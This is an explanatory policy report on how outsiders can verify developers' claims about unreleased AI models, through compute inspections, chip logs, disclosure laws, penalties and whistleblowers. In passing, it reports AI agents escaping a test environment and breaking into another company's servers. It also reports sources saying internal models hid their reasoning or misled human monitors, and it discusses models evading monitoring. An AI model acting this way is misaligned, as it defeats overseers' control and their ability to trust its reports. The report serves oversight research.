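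Shavit estimated that about 232 inspectors could catch runs of 10^25 FLOP worldwide, if there were 10 million chips and each inspector checked 1,000 a year. That is fewer than the 280 inspectors the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021. There are now about 20 million frontier AI chips, so twice as many inspectors would be needed. Each sixfold improvement in algorithms would multiply the number needed by six, because developers could reach the same capability with smaller runs.

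The logs also have gaps. Chips that run other software, such as climate models, might need exemptions until inspectors can reliably distinguish that work from AI training. Many older chips lack the necessary security features. Someone with unlimited physical access can defeat a chip's protections, so Shavit wants inspectors to check chips for damage in person. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) warns that tampered chips could exchange data without logging it, or that a company could hide some of the signed records.

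Even accurate logs can leave work unexplained. Chips often repeat calculations during training to save memory, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives the example of a run declared as 10^25 FLOP that took 1.5 × 10^25. A company could claim that the extra 0.5 × 10^25 FLOP went to repeated calculations when it had used them for something else. Inspectors could test that claim by rerunning part of the work.

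The weakest part is probably the register of chips. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) argue that as dangerous models need less computing power, it stays feasible to monitor known chips but not to find hidden ones. They report that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier chips to an owner. Satellites may miss sites that use less than about 10 megawatts, which is enough to run roughly 10,000 H100s. In 90 days, a 10-megawatt site could perform about 3 × 10^25 FLOP, almost enough to train the 200-billion-parameter example model.

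### What works now, and who still needs trust

| Tool | Status in late 2026 | What outsiders still have to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Hash commitments | In large-scale use | The company's account of how it produced the file |
| Signed test scores | Prototype with a small model | The chip maker, and whoever designed the test |
| Zero-knowledge proofs of a model's answers | Prototypes, one of them tested on a model with well over 32 billion parameters | That the model in the proof matches the one staff use |
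| Zero-knowledge proofs of a whole training run | Far too slow for large models | The company's own training reports |
| Chip activity logs | A design with unsolved problems | Chip makers, inspectors and the register of chips |

A developer could soon use the more advanced of these tools in an evaluation. For instance, it could use hashes to commit to a list of its internal models, and to each model's weights, at the start of an evaluator's visit. If a model missing from the list came to light later, the company couldn't claim to have declared it. The hashes would cost the company almost nothing and reveal none of its methods.

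Evaluators would still have to design the tests, find ways to bring out each model's full abilities and look for models missing from the list. Cryptography and secure hardware would mainly spare the public from having to trust evaluators about the arithmetic and which model they tested. Brundage and colleagues want the leading companies to run early pilots of the two highest assurance levels.

Chip logs would also need legal backing, because a company could evade them by leaving some of its chips out of the system. Shavit would treat a refusal to cooperate as a sign of guilt, as in a financial audit. Refusal is much stronger evidence of guilt when the law requires every company to take part.

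## What must developers tell governments, and what happens if it is false?

California and the European Union already require developers to report on some unreleased models, and New York and Illinois will do so from 1 January 2027. But the American laws are about catastrophic risk, and a developer could comply with them fully without telling the regulator how many internal models it has or how capable they are.

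### California's confidential summaries

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Its main duties apply to "large frontier developers", which have trained or started to train such a model and had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

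A large developer must publish a framework that explains how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is the risk that a model contributes to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. The incident counts only if the model contributed by giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without real human oversight, or escaping control. The framework must also cover risks from internal use, such as a model getting around the company's oversight.

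Under SB 53, the company must publish a transparency report with summaries of its risk assessments when it releases a frontier model. A model that stays inside the company doesn't need a report, because the law counts a model as deployed only when a third party can use it. Giving an outside evaluator access to the model doesn't count as deployment.

For models it uses internally, the company must instead send summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments to California's Office of Emergency Services every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. Only officials who need the summaries may see them, and the public can't obtain them through a records request. From 2027 the office will publish a yearly report with anonymised information about safety incidents, but it doesn't have to publish anything about the summaries.

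An earlier version of the bill would have made these assessments public. Late amendments made them confidential and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to a California Legislature bill analysis.

The threshold leaves out most of Anthropic's 2026 Claude models, so they aren't frontier models under SB 53. A similar model that Anthropic didn't release wouldn't be one either. A single model above the threshold brings a developer under the law, but the developer's duties cover only its models above that level. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions every year from 2027, and must consider whether outsiders could verify which models the law covers.

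### New York's register and Illinois's audit

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amendment to it on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amended text, in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), closely follows California's law. New York's law applies only to models that a company develops, deploys or operates at least partly in New York.

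New York's regulator, a new office in the Department of Financial Services, has somewhat more power than California's. A company needs the office's agreement to report less often than every three months. The office may also share internal-use summaries with other government bodies, while California's law expressly allows this only for incident reports and reports from employees.

Large developers must also register with the New York office, giving their names, addresses, main owners and contact people. Kwon and Casper point out that the state learns from this which companies to watch, but nothing about their internal systems. However, the office may consider additional reporting requirements if they would improve safety and transparency. That could allow it to require a list of internal models without a new law.

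Illinois goes further by requiring an outside audit every year. The governor signed the law, SB 315, on 6 July 2026, and most of its heavier duties start in 2028 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The duty to send internal-use summaries has no start date of its own, so it appears to begin when the law takes effect in January 2027.

Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, neither the auditor nor the company may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the result. The company must provide everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of documents it has published. It may require auditors to read sensitive material on its premises and may limit the notes they take. It must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days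 of receiving it.

The auditor checks whether the company has complied with the law and followed its framework, not what its models can do. But the audit could still reveal an internal model. If the company commits in its framework to assessing every model before extensive internal use, the auditor needs a list of those models to confirm that it did. If the framework is vague, the auditor has less to check.

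### The European Union

The EU's AI Act applies to more models because its threshold is a tenth of the American one. It presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The European Commission explains that companies must notify it when they know they are developing such a model, and the Act gives them two weeks to do so. Of the duties described here, this comes closest to requiring a list of models, because it can apply before a release.

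The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) explains how companies can meet their duties under the Act, and most of the relevant companies have signed it. According to BCLP's *The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, signatories send the EU's AI Office a detailed report on a model's risks and safeguards before placing the model on the market. Kwon and Casper find that the AI Office mainly receives the company's general safety framework when a model is used only in-house.

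It is uncertain whether the Act covers purely internal models. Its scope provision mentions general-purpose models only in connection with placing them on the market. But a recital treats a model as placed on the market once its developer builds it into a system and puts that system into service, and the Act defines "putting into service" to include a company's own use. Kwon and Casper conclude that most internal models used for real work would qualify, since staff usually connect them to tools and company systems. No court appears to have tested this reading.

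The AI Office can also ask developers questions. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, obtain access to models for evaluation and require companies to reduce risks, as Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) explains. It can fine a company up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* notes that companies can be fined for incomplete or misleading answers as well as for refusals. The office could therefore ask a developer to name its most capable internal model, and the developer would risk a large fine if it lied.

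| | California | New York | Illinois | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force in December 2026? | Yes | No, from January 2027 | No, from January 2027, with audits from 2028 | Yes |
| What triggers a report on an internal model | Internal use of a model above 10^26 FLOP | The same, with a link to New York | The same as California | Training a model above 10^25 FLOP, or a request from the AI Office |
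| Who receives it | Office of Emergency Services | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security | AI Office |
| When | Every three months, or on a schedule the company chooses | Every three months, or on a schedule the office accepts | Every three months, or on an agreed schedule | Within two weeks for the notification |
| Maximum penalty for a false statement | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher |
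| What the public sees | The company's framework | The company's framework | The framework and a redacted audit report, from 2028 | At most, summaries |

The state laws may not survive in their present form. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) reports that in December 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that stand in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard". An executive order can't repeal a state law by itself, but a court ruling or a new federal law could override one.

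### What a quarterly summary misses

A company's framework must explain how it reviews risks before using a model "extensively" in-house, but neither California nor New York defines that word. Kwon and Casper ask whether it depends on how long staff use a model, how many of them do, or how much they rely on it. A company could honestly regard several months of use by its research team as testing rather than extensive use.

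Internal models also change between reports. Kwon and Casper describe a system that a company assesses in January, then retrains daily and connects to new tools throughout February. By March it may be much more capable, though each change looked too small to report. Mythos Preview was in use at Anthropic for at least six weeks before its announcement, so a quarterly summary could easily have arrived after the announcement.

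Regulators also receive only summaries of the assessments, not the test results behind them. When Kwon and Casper wrote in January 2026, neither state had an independent way to check the summaries. Illinois's audit will provide a partial check, but not until 2028.

IAPS, the think tank that published Acharya and Delaney's essay, proposed a fuller report in April 2026. A developer would write one whenever it began using a substantially more capable or riskier model in-house, and would have to argue that this was safe. The regulator therefore wouldn't have to wait until the end of the quarter to learn about the model. The same document is meant to satisfy California, New York and the EU.

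The report would cover two threats, an AI system misbehaving on its own and an employee misusing one. For each, the developer would examine means, motive and opportunity. For a misbehaving model, means would include whether it was skilled enough to evade monitoring, motive would include whether tests had found signs of hidden goals, and opportunity would include which company systems it could change. A regulator would learn about the model's capabilities as well as the company's conclusion about risk. But the developer would write the report, so someone else would have to check that the report covered the right model.

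### What a lie costs

All three state laws ban materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from a developer's frontier models, whether made publicly or in reports to officials. The bans don't cover every claim about capability.

| Statement or omission | Would SB 53's ban apply if it were false or misleading? |
|---|---|
| "None of our frontier models could help a novice make a biological weapon." | Yes |
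| "We assessed every model that our framework covers." | Yes, for a large developer |
| "We have no model that scores above 180 on the AECI." | Probably not, because the claim isn't about catastrophic risk |
| "Our new model poses no catastrophic risk", about a model trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP | Probably not, because the model is below the threshold |
| The company says nothing about a new internal model | No, but leaving the model out of a required summary could make the summary misleading |

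A company can also defend a false statement by showing that the statement was made in good faith and was reasonable at the time. Without this defence, companies might refuse to make any claims about the most a model can do, because a new elicitation method could later prove an honest claim wrong. But the defence also gives companies a reason to test less, since a developer that never tested a model for a dangerous skill can more easily say it believed the model was safe. The belief must also be reasonable, which limits this excuse, and a court would probably expect a frontier developer to run the tests its rivals run.

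The American penalties are too small to deter a company with a lot to gain. Anthropic spends $1 million on computing about every 14 minutes, at the rate Josh You estimated for the third quarter of 2026. Suppose a company conceals a model for two years by sending eight misleading summaries to each state, and each summary counts as a separate violation. The maximum penalties would total $52 million, with $8 million in California and $22 million each in New York and Illinois. If the chance of being caught is 20%, the expected penalty is about $10 million. In the earlier example, hiding a model was worth $1 billion, so with the same chance of being caught, only a penalty above $5 billion would have deterred the company.

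Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that lawmakers cut the act's penalties from $10 million and $30 million in the first version to $1 million and $3 million. Even the original penalties would have been far too low in this example. The EU's limit of 3% of annual turnover reaches $5 billion only for a company with turnover of about $167 billion.

Even a small fine can matter, because a finding that a company lied to a regulator would damage its reputation with customers and governments and help anyone else who wanted to sue. Kwon and Casper suggest stronger consequences, including fines that rise with revenue, a ban on releasing models until the company complies, and personal liability for executives who knowingly misrepresent internal systems. Personal liability could be especially effective, because the person deciding whether to sign a false statement would also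 face the penalty for it.

### What companies tell investors

A false claim can cost a developer far more in investor lawsuits than in state penalties. Rule 10b-5, the main US rule against securities fraud, bars a company from deceiving investors about facts that matter to them when they buy or sell its shares. Suppose a company worth $500 billion falsely claims to have a model far ahead of its rivals' and its shares fall by 4% when the truth comes out. Shareholders would lose $20 billion. They usually recover only a small part of such losses in court, but even 1% would be $200 million, or 200 times California's maximum penalty for one violation.

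The rule can also apply to a false denial. In *Basic Inc. v. Levinson* (1988), a company had denied three times that it was in merger talks before announcing a merger. Shareholders who had sold before the announcement sued because they had missed the higher price. The US Supreme Court held that whether the talks mattered to investors depended on how likely the merger was and how important it would be to the company. By the same reasoning, a listed developer that falsely denied having a much stronger internal model could owe money to people who sold their shares too cheaply.

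But the Court also noted that answering "no comment" is in effect silence, which isn't misleading unless the company has a duty to speak. A developer can therefore protect itself by never discussing unreleased models. In *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Court confirmed that a complete omission can't support this kind of claim under Rule 10b-5, though a half-truth can.

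The rules are stricter when a company first sells shares to the public. It must file a registration statement with the facts that securities law requires. Investors can sue if the document misstates an important fact or leaves out a required one, and they don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive them. A precise factual claim about an internal model is therefore much stronger evidence in a registration statement than in a blog post.

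In the documents for its planned share sale, Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" its threshold for AI-accelerated research. The wording matters because some US courts have found it misleading for a company to warn that something might happen when it knew it already had. Anthropic's private estimate was just below the threshold, which is consistent with this wording, but an investor would have learned more from the estimate itself.

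Securities law also protects investors, not the public, so it covers a company's models only to the extent that they affect the value of its shares. A model's ability to help make a biological weapon might matter a great deal to a government but hardly affect the share price, at least until something goes wrong.

### Testing by the US government

Congress has not passed an equivalent of the state laws. A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework to give the US government access to the strongest models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement. But on 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Another Lawfare article, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New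 De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), calls the result a licensing system in practice.

The arrangement covers internal models late, and may never cover some of them. Anthropic's staff had been using Mythos Preview for at least 15 weeks when a comparable model became public. Access 30 days before that release would have covered less than a third of that period. A model that a company never intends to release, such as Anthropic's Model 2, has no release date from which to count back 30 days.

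Outsiders also know little about how the tests work. The Information reported in November 2026 that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework. Without knowing which skills officials test or what result would lead them to object, the public can learn very little from a model's release after a test. Officials may have found nothing dangerous, found something but accepted the company's safeguards, or not tested the relevant skill.

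Confidential testing can still protect people who never see the results. If an agency learns that a model can find flaws in power-grid software, it can warn the operators before the model is released. It can also compare what several companies have told it. But confidential testing gives the public a reason to trust a company only if they trust the agency's skill and independence, and governments have their own interests. A government may be reluctant to publicise the weaknesses of its country's companies if it wants them to stay ahead, or may exaggerate a company's weaknesses during a dispute with it.

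Tests by a second government can give the public more evidence about a model. The UK's AISI publishes some of its findings, such as those from its simulated cyberattack. The United States has asked that its agencies test models before AISI does. If that left AISI less time before a release, the public could lose some of that evidence. Testing first would let US agencies deal with national security concerns before a company shared the model abroad, but a short head start should be enough for that.

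### Proposals in Congress

By December 2026, members of Congress had made three major proposals for regulating frontier AI, none of which is law. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) reports that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. They differ in how well they would help officials check what a company's internal models can do.

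| Proposal | Main feature for checking capabilities | Likely weakness for internal models |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Government evaluations, without binding federal safety standards | Companies would have fewer fixed requirements to meet |
| MONITOR Act | Approval before an advanced model's release | A company needs no approval for a model it never releases |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside AI companies | Most measures would take 18 months to start |

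The SAFE AI Act is the most promising for catching false reports, because evaluators inside a company could compare its reports with the models they see staff using. The Act's usefulness would depend on whether the evaluators could ask about models the company hadn't mentioned. In November 2026, Amodei called for legislation that would similarly place evaluators inside companies and would give the government power to block risky training.

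The way a bill defines deployment can weaken the oversight it creates. Kwon and Casper examine the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, introduced in September 2025, which would let the Department of Energy request a developer's code, training data and model weights. The bill would ban developers from deploying a model without complying, but a model counts as deployed only when it leaves the developer's custody. A company could therefore use a powerful model internally for years without triggering the ban. Officials could still request its weights, but only if they knew the model existed.

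### Objections to mandatory reporting

Critics worry that the leading companies will write the rules to suit themselves. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture". A company with hundreds of lawyers can afford requirements that might ruin a small competitor, so it may welcome them.

Industry influence has more visibly weakened these laws. New York's legislature originally passed an audit requirement like Illinois's, but it was dropped after months of negotiations in which industry had heavy influence, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026). Illinois kept its requirement despite a fierce campaign by the technology industry. Anthropic and OpenAI didn't join that campaign, perhaps because they wanted outside checks or because they expected to cope with an audit more easily than their rivals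 could.

The revenue threshold partly addresses the concern about small companies, since the internal-use summaries and audits apply only above $500 million a year. But a start-up could raise billions from investors, train a model with more than 10^26 FLOP and use it only for its own research. With nothing on sale, it might have almost no revenue and so never have to send a summary. It would then have the fewest duties despite hiding more from the public than most companies. A threshold based on spending as well as revenue would close this gap.

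The paperwork seems manageable for companies of this size. The internal-use requirements are so similar that a developer could probably send nearly the same summary to all three states, even though Levi and colleagues describe the state laws as a growing patchwork. Listing and assessing the models will take more work, as Charnock and colleagues expect, but a careful company would need to do much of this anyway to know which models its staff were using and what those models could do.

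Leaks are a more serious concern. A detailed file on every leading developer's best unreleased models would be valuable to foreign spies and rival companies, and a state emergency office may not be equipped to protect it. The current summaries contain little detail, which reduces this danger but also makes them less useful. Kwon and Casper point to banking, nuclear power and medicine, where regulators routinely handle commercial secrets. Illinois allows on-site reading, which avoids creating another copy.

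None of these laws gives officials a reliable way to notice that a company has left a model out. The EU can ask direct questions, and Illinois's auditors may come across an undeclared model, but both depend largely on what the company shows them. Kwon and Casper conclude that people inside the company may be the only reliable source of information about violations.

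## Can employees reveal what a company leaves out?

Employees can help most with completeness claims, which are the hardest kind for anyone else to check. An auditor has to search for a model that a company left off its list, but the engineers who trained it already know it exists. If a company says it trained only five models this year, one employee can show that the claim is false by naming a sixth.

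### A lie that many people know about

Employees can make an official statement more believable even if none of them reports anything, because a lie stays hidden only if everyone who knows about it keeps quiet. Suppose a company gives a regulator a false list of models and 50 employees know it is false. If each has a 3% chance of reporting it, independently of the others, the chance that nobody does is 0.97^50, or about 22%.

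In the earlier example, where 30 of 100 companies were hiding a model, employees would then expose 23 or 24 of the 30. If there were no false reports, there would be about a 9% chance that a company whose employees had all stayed silent was hiding a model. That is almost as reassuring as finding nothing in an audit that had an 80% chance of detecting a hidden model.

The table gives the chance that the lie stays hidden, which depends heavily on how many people know about it and how willing they are to report it.

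| Employees who know | Each has a 1% chance of reporting | 3% chance | 10% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 95% | 86% | 59% |
| 12 | 89% | 69% | 28% |
| 50 | 61% | 22% | 0.5% |
| 200 | 13% | 0.2% | Below 0.1% |

But real employees don't decide independently, because they have the same managers, own shares in the same company and hear about the same dismissals. Suppose a company is equally likely to have an open culture, where each of the 50 has a 6% chance of reporting the lie, or a fearful one, where nobody would report it. The average chance is still 3%, but the lie now stays hidden about 52% of the time. Each employee may also assume that someone else has already reported it. But once one person has spoken, a second may find it easier to do so.

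### From silence agreements to whistleblower laws

Until 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign non-disparagement terms, which barred them from ever criticising the company. Those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo put nearly $2 million at risk by refusing to sign. OpenAI backed down after the press covered the story.

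In June 2024, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence" (reprinted in VentureBeat's *More OpenAI researchers slam company on safety, call for right to warn*). They objected that confidentiality agreements let them raise concerns only with the companies. Ordinary whistleblower laws didn't help much, because they protect people who report illegal acts, and many of the risks that worried the signatories weren't illegal. Employees who want to reveal a hidden model face the same gap, since a company can often keep a model secret legally.

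California's SB 53 has partly closed this gap since January 2026. According to the text on FindLaw, a developer can't punish a "covered employee" for reporting a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk, or use a contract to prevent the report. The employee may go to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority, or a manager or colleague with the power to act. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* says covered employees are those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. It is unclear whether that means a small safety team or a large part of the staff.

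Any employee, covered or not, can report a violation of SB 53 itself. LawAI notes that violations include false statements by the company about catastrophic risk, so employees now have legal protection when they report such statements. But a company that hides a model trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP, which is below the law's threshold, may not have violated the law. To be protected, an employee who reported that model would have to show reasonable cause to believe that it posed a catastrophic danger. Someone who expected it to cause 40 deaths might have no protection, because that falls short of the law's definition of a catastrophic risk.

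SB 53 does make retaliation easier to prove. Once an employee shows that a protected report probably contributed to their dismissal, the company needs clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. A court can also block the dismissal temporarily, and when deciding whether to do so, it must consider whether the dismissal would frighten other employees. The state's fine for retaliation is only $10,000, so a lawsuit by the employee is a much greater threat.

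Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed who the law protects. According to a California Assembly analysis, one amendment removed contractors. This matters because developers often hire contractors to test models for dangerous behaviour. New York's general whistleblower law is broader because it covers contractors and protects warnings about dangers that break no law.

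Six senators from both parties proposed national rules in the U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025). Sayidali and colleagues consider it the strongest proposal so far. It would protect employees who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if the danger doesn't involve dozens of deaths. LegisTrack's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* adds that the bill covers contractors, who could complain to the Department of Labor and then go to federal court. An employee who won could get their job back and double their lost pay.

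The bill was still in committee in June 2026, according to Legisletter's *S. 1792*. That month two of its sponsors offered almost the same text as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes. In mid-September, a coalition letter published by the advocacy group ARI (2026) still listed whistleblower protections among measures deserving Congress's attention.

Since November 2025, the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* has been open to anyone with a professional connection to a developer of general-purpose AI models, which should include contractors. They can remain anonymous when they send documents and when they answer follow-up questions through a secure inbox. eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* explains that EU protection against retaliation didn't automatically apply to reports about the AI Act until 2 August 2026. That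 protection may still do little for someone employed in San Francisco, since European employment protections don't normally extend to Californian contracts.

### Choosing whom to tell

An employee who discovers that a list is incomplete can report it to several people, but those with the most power to expose the omission are often the riskiest to approach.

| Channel | Protection | Reach | Main risk to the employee |
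|---|---|---|---|
| Internal hotline | SB 53 requires an anonymous channel at large developers | Managers, with quarterly reports to directors | The company works out who sent the report |
| Board | Probably the same as for telling a manager | People who can overrule the chief executive | Managers treat the report as disloyal |
| Regulator | SB 53 in California, and EU law since August 2026 | Officials, some of whom can demand documents | The regulator does nothing, or the employee's name gets out |
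| Outside evaluator | None specific in SB 53 | An expert who may be able to check the records | Dismissal for sharing confidential information |
| Press | None specific in SB 53 | The public, Congress and rival companies | Dismissal, a lawsuit or lost shares |

The internal hotline is the easiest place for an employee to start, and the company can correct an honest mistake within days. SB 53 requires the company to tell the employee each month what it has done about the report, so they can go to a regulator if the company does nothing. But LawAI warns that companies could probably identify many employees who report anonymously, and the law doesn't expressly forbid them to try. An employee is easier to identify if only 12 people know about the model.

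Directors can make executives correct a false statement, but going to them directly can be risky for employees. In *OpenAI #8*, Mowshowitz relays the account of Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who sent the board a memo about weak security after a major incident. Aschenbrenner said he received an official warning for sharing the memo, and OpenAI later fired him. Under SB 53, large developers must now pass hotline reports to directors every quarter, so employees don't have to approach the board themselves. The company does not share a report with any officer or director accused in it.

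A regulator can do more than a board if executives and directors are involved in the lie. But LawAI notes that California's Attorney General has no clear mandate to act on a danger that breaks no law, and that the state's external channels don't guarantee anonymity. SB 53's phrase "federal authority" may not include members of Congress, so an employee who told a senator could be taking a legal risk.

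Going public reaches the most people and can influence legislation. LaCasse (2026), in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, cites a report that an Anthropic researcher's resignation was the main motivation for a bipartisan Senate bill on AI safety. But an employee who goes public gives up most control over what happens next. A journalist may publish technical details that help rivals, and the company may identify the source from those details alone.

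### The dismissals at OpenAI

A dispute at OpenAI in October 2026 shows the risk of talking to outside evaluators. In July, the company revealed that a large group of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. OpenAI brought in METR to investigate. On 9 September, Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) wrote to OpenAI that new reporting and research suggested the company might have limited the outside audit.

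On 1 October, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers for allegedly giving confidential information to an outside AI safety organisation (Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports*, 2026). The researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, responded with a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) gives both the company's account and the researchers'.

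Korbak said OpenAI told him he was fired for the way he communicated with METR, but gave him no details. He said talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep advanced AI possible to monitor, and the researchers wrote that he carefully removed sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

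OpenAI said its investigation found that the three had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. It denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out, and said it couldn't do its work without a high degree of trust.

Both accounts could be partly true, since an employee can break a rule about documents while doing work the company assigned. OpenAI hasn't said publicly what information the researchers mishandled, so outsiders can't judge whether the rule was clear or the breach was serious. Neither account suggests that the researchers revealed a hidden model.

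SB 53 might not protect employees who tell an outside evaluator that their company has left out a model. Evaluators aren't on the law's list of people an employee may tell, although an evaluator may be the person best able to recognise the omission. The company can decide how freely its staff may speak to an evaluator, and can punish those who say too much.

The researchers feared that the dismissals, and what OpenAI said about them, had made colleagues less willing to disagree openly. This could happen even if OpenAI acted fairly, because colleagues may not know which rule the three broke. If each employee's chance of reporting fell from 3% to 1%, a lie known to 50 people would stay hidden 61% of the time, up from 22%. OpenAI could reduce this effect by stating in writing what employees may tell an evaluator and who decides when they are unsure.

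### How much weight to give anonymous sources

Some employees have spoken to the press without giving their names. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), published by Axios on 24 November 2026, draws on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside the two companies. It reports that both had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones and were struggling to make them safe enough to release. People inside and outside the companies were debating whether to keep future frontier models in-house, or whether to train new ones at all.

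Outsiders can compare part of this testimony with the charts that OpenAI and Anthropic published within two weeks of the article. The charts support the claim that stronger models existed, but they don't settle whether the models were "far more powerful". The sources may also have meant a model on neither chart.

The sources also described behaviour that the charts couldn't show. They said the most advanced internal models sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version of it for human monitors. If they are right, an upper-bound claim about these models would be much harder to believe, since a model that misleads its monitors might also hide what it can do. Outsiders couldn't check the sources' account from the article, but an evaluator with access to the models' logs could.

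Two dozen sources may provide far fewer than two dozen separate pieces of evidence. Someone familiar with a debate may not have used the model, and 20 people who heard about it at the same meeting add little to what the first one said. Readers also don't know how many sources worked at each company. A reporter can ask each source how they know and look for documents, but readers have to trust that the reporter did this well.

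Sources may also have mixed motives. Some told Mills they feared that executives would put profits before safety, and people who want a slowdown have a reason to emphasise how strong the models are. An employee with shares might gain if investors came to believe the company was far ahead, but lose if the same news led a government to block a release. Readers can't tell which of these motives an anonymous source has.

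The companies' replies provide a little more evidence. OpenAI pointed to new safety requirements that could slow its releases, and Anthropic said that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe. In the replies Mills quotes, neither company disputed that it had much stronger models. A false denial could expose a listed company to lawsuits, so the absence of any denial makes the claim somewhat more believable. But a company might also leave the claim undenied because it is happy for investors to believe it.

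### What employees may not know or be free to say

A company can limit what its employees know by dividing up the work. One team may prepare the data and another may keep the chips running, without either learning how capable the finished model is. In the table, the chance of keeping the secret rises from 22% to 69% when 12 people know it instead of 50. A frontier training run involves too many people to hide easily, but five researchers could train an existing model further in one dangerous skill.

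Even people who know about a model may not know that the company failed to declare it. The summaries that developers send to California are confidential, so most employees never see them and can't tell if a model has been left out. If a company showed its staff the same list of models it gave the regulator, anyone who had worked on a missing model could notice the omission. This would take very little effort, and a company that had reported honestly would have little reason to refuse.

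Employees who own shares in their company have a strong financial reason to stay silent. For someone with $2 million in shares, a 20% chance of losing them is an expected loss of $400,000, and exposing the company could also reduce the value of any shares they kept. A whistleblower award might offset these losses. When a tip leads to penalties above $1 million, the US Securities and Exchange Commission can pay the whistleblower 10% to 30% of the money it collects. An employee could qualify if the company had misled investors about its models, but not if they knew only that a model was dangerous.

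Trade-secret law is another obstacle. The US Defend Trade Secrets Act protects someone who discloses a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected violation of law. It doesn't protect someone who tells a journalist, and keeping a model hidden may not break any law. Companies need some protection, since an employee who sold a training method to a rival could otherwise claim to be a whistleblower.

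Employees can also make false reports. Someone may not realise that an unfamiliar code name refers to a declared model, or may make a false accusation after a quarrel with a manager. If each of a company's 5,000 employees had a 1 in 5,000 chance of falsely reporting a hidden model, about 63% of honest companies would face at least one false report. In the example of 100 companies, a report would then raise the probability of a hidden model only from 30% to just under 40%. A report is far more useful if it gives the model's internal name, the cluster that trained it and the dates, because an auditor with access to the company's records can check those details.

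## What should be disclosed, to whom and how soon?

The details that let an auditor check an employee's report about a hidden model could also help a rival or a thief if they became public. Developers and lawmakers therefore have to decide who should learn what about an unreleased model, and when.

### The case against full openness

Rivals can benefit from learning that a capability exists, even without learning how it works, because they then know the goal is reachable and can move staff and computing power towards it. Those that discover they are behind may also sacrifice safety to catch up. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023) warns that sharing test results before a release could lead competitors to rush out their own models and spend less time on safety.

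Disclosures can also reveal research plans. Charnock and colleagues note that if a developer describes how its internal models relate to its public ones, competitors may learn of a new pretraining run well before release. A description of the company's safeguards could help attackers, or a misaligned model, get around them. A company that must publish whatever it finds also has an incentive to examine its own practices less closely.

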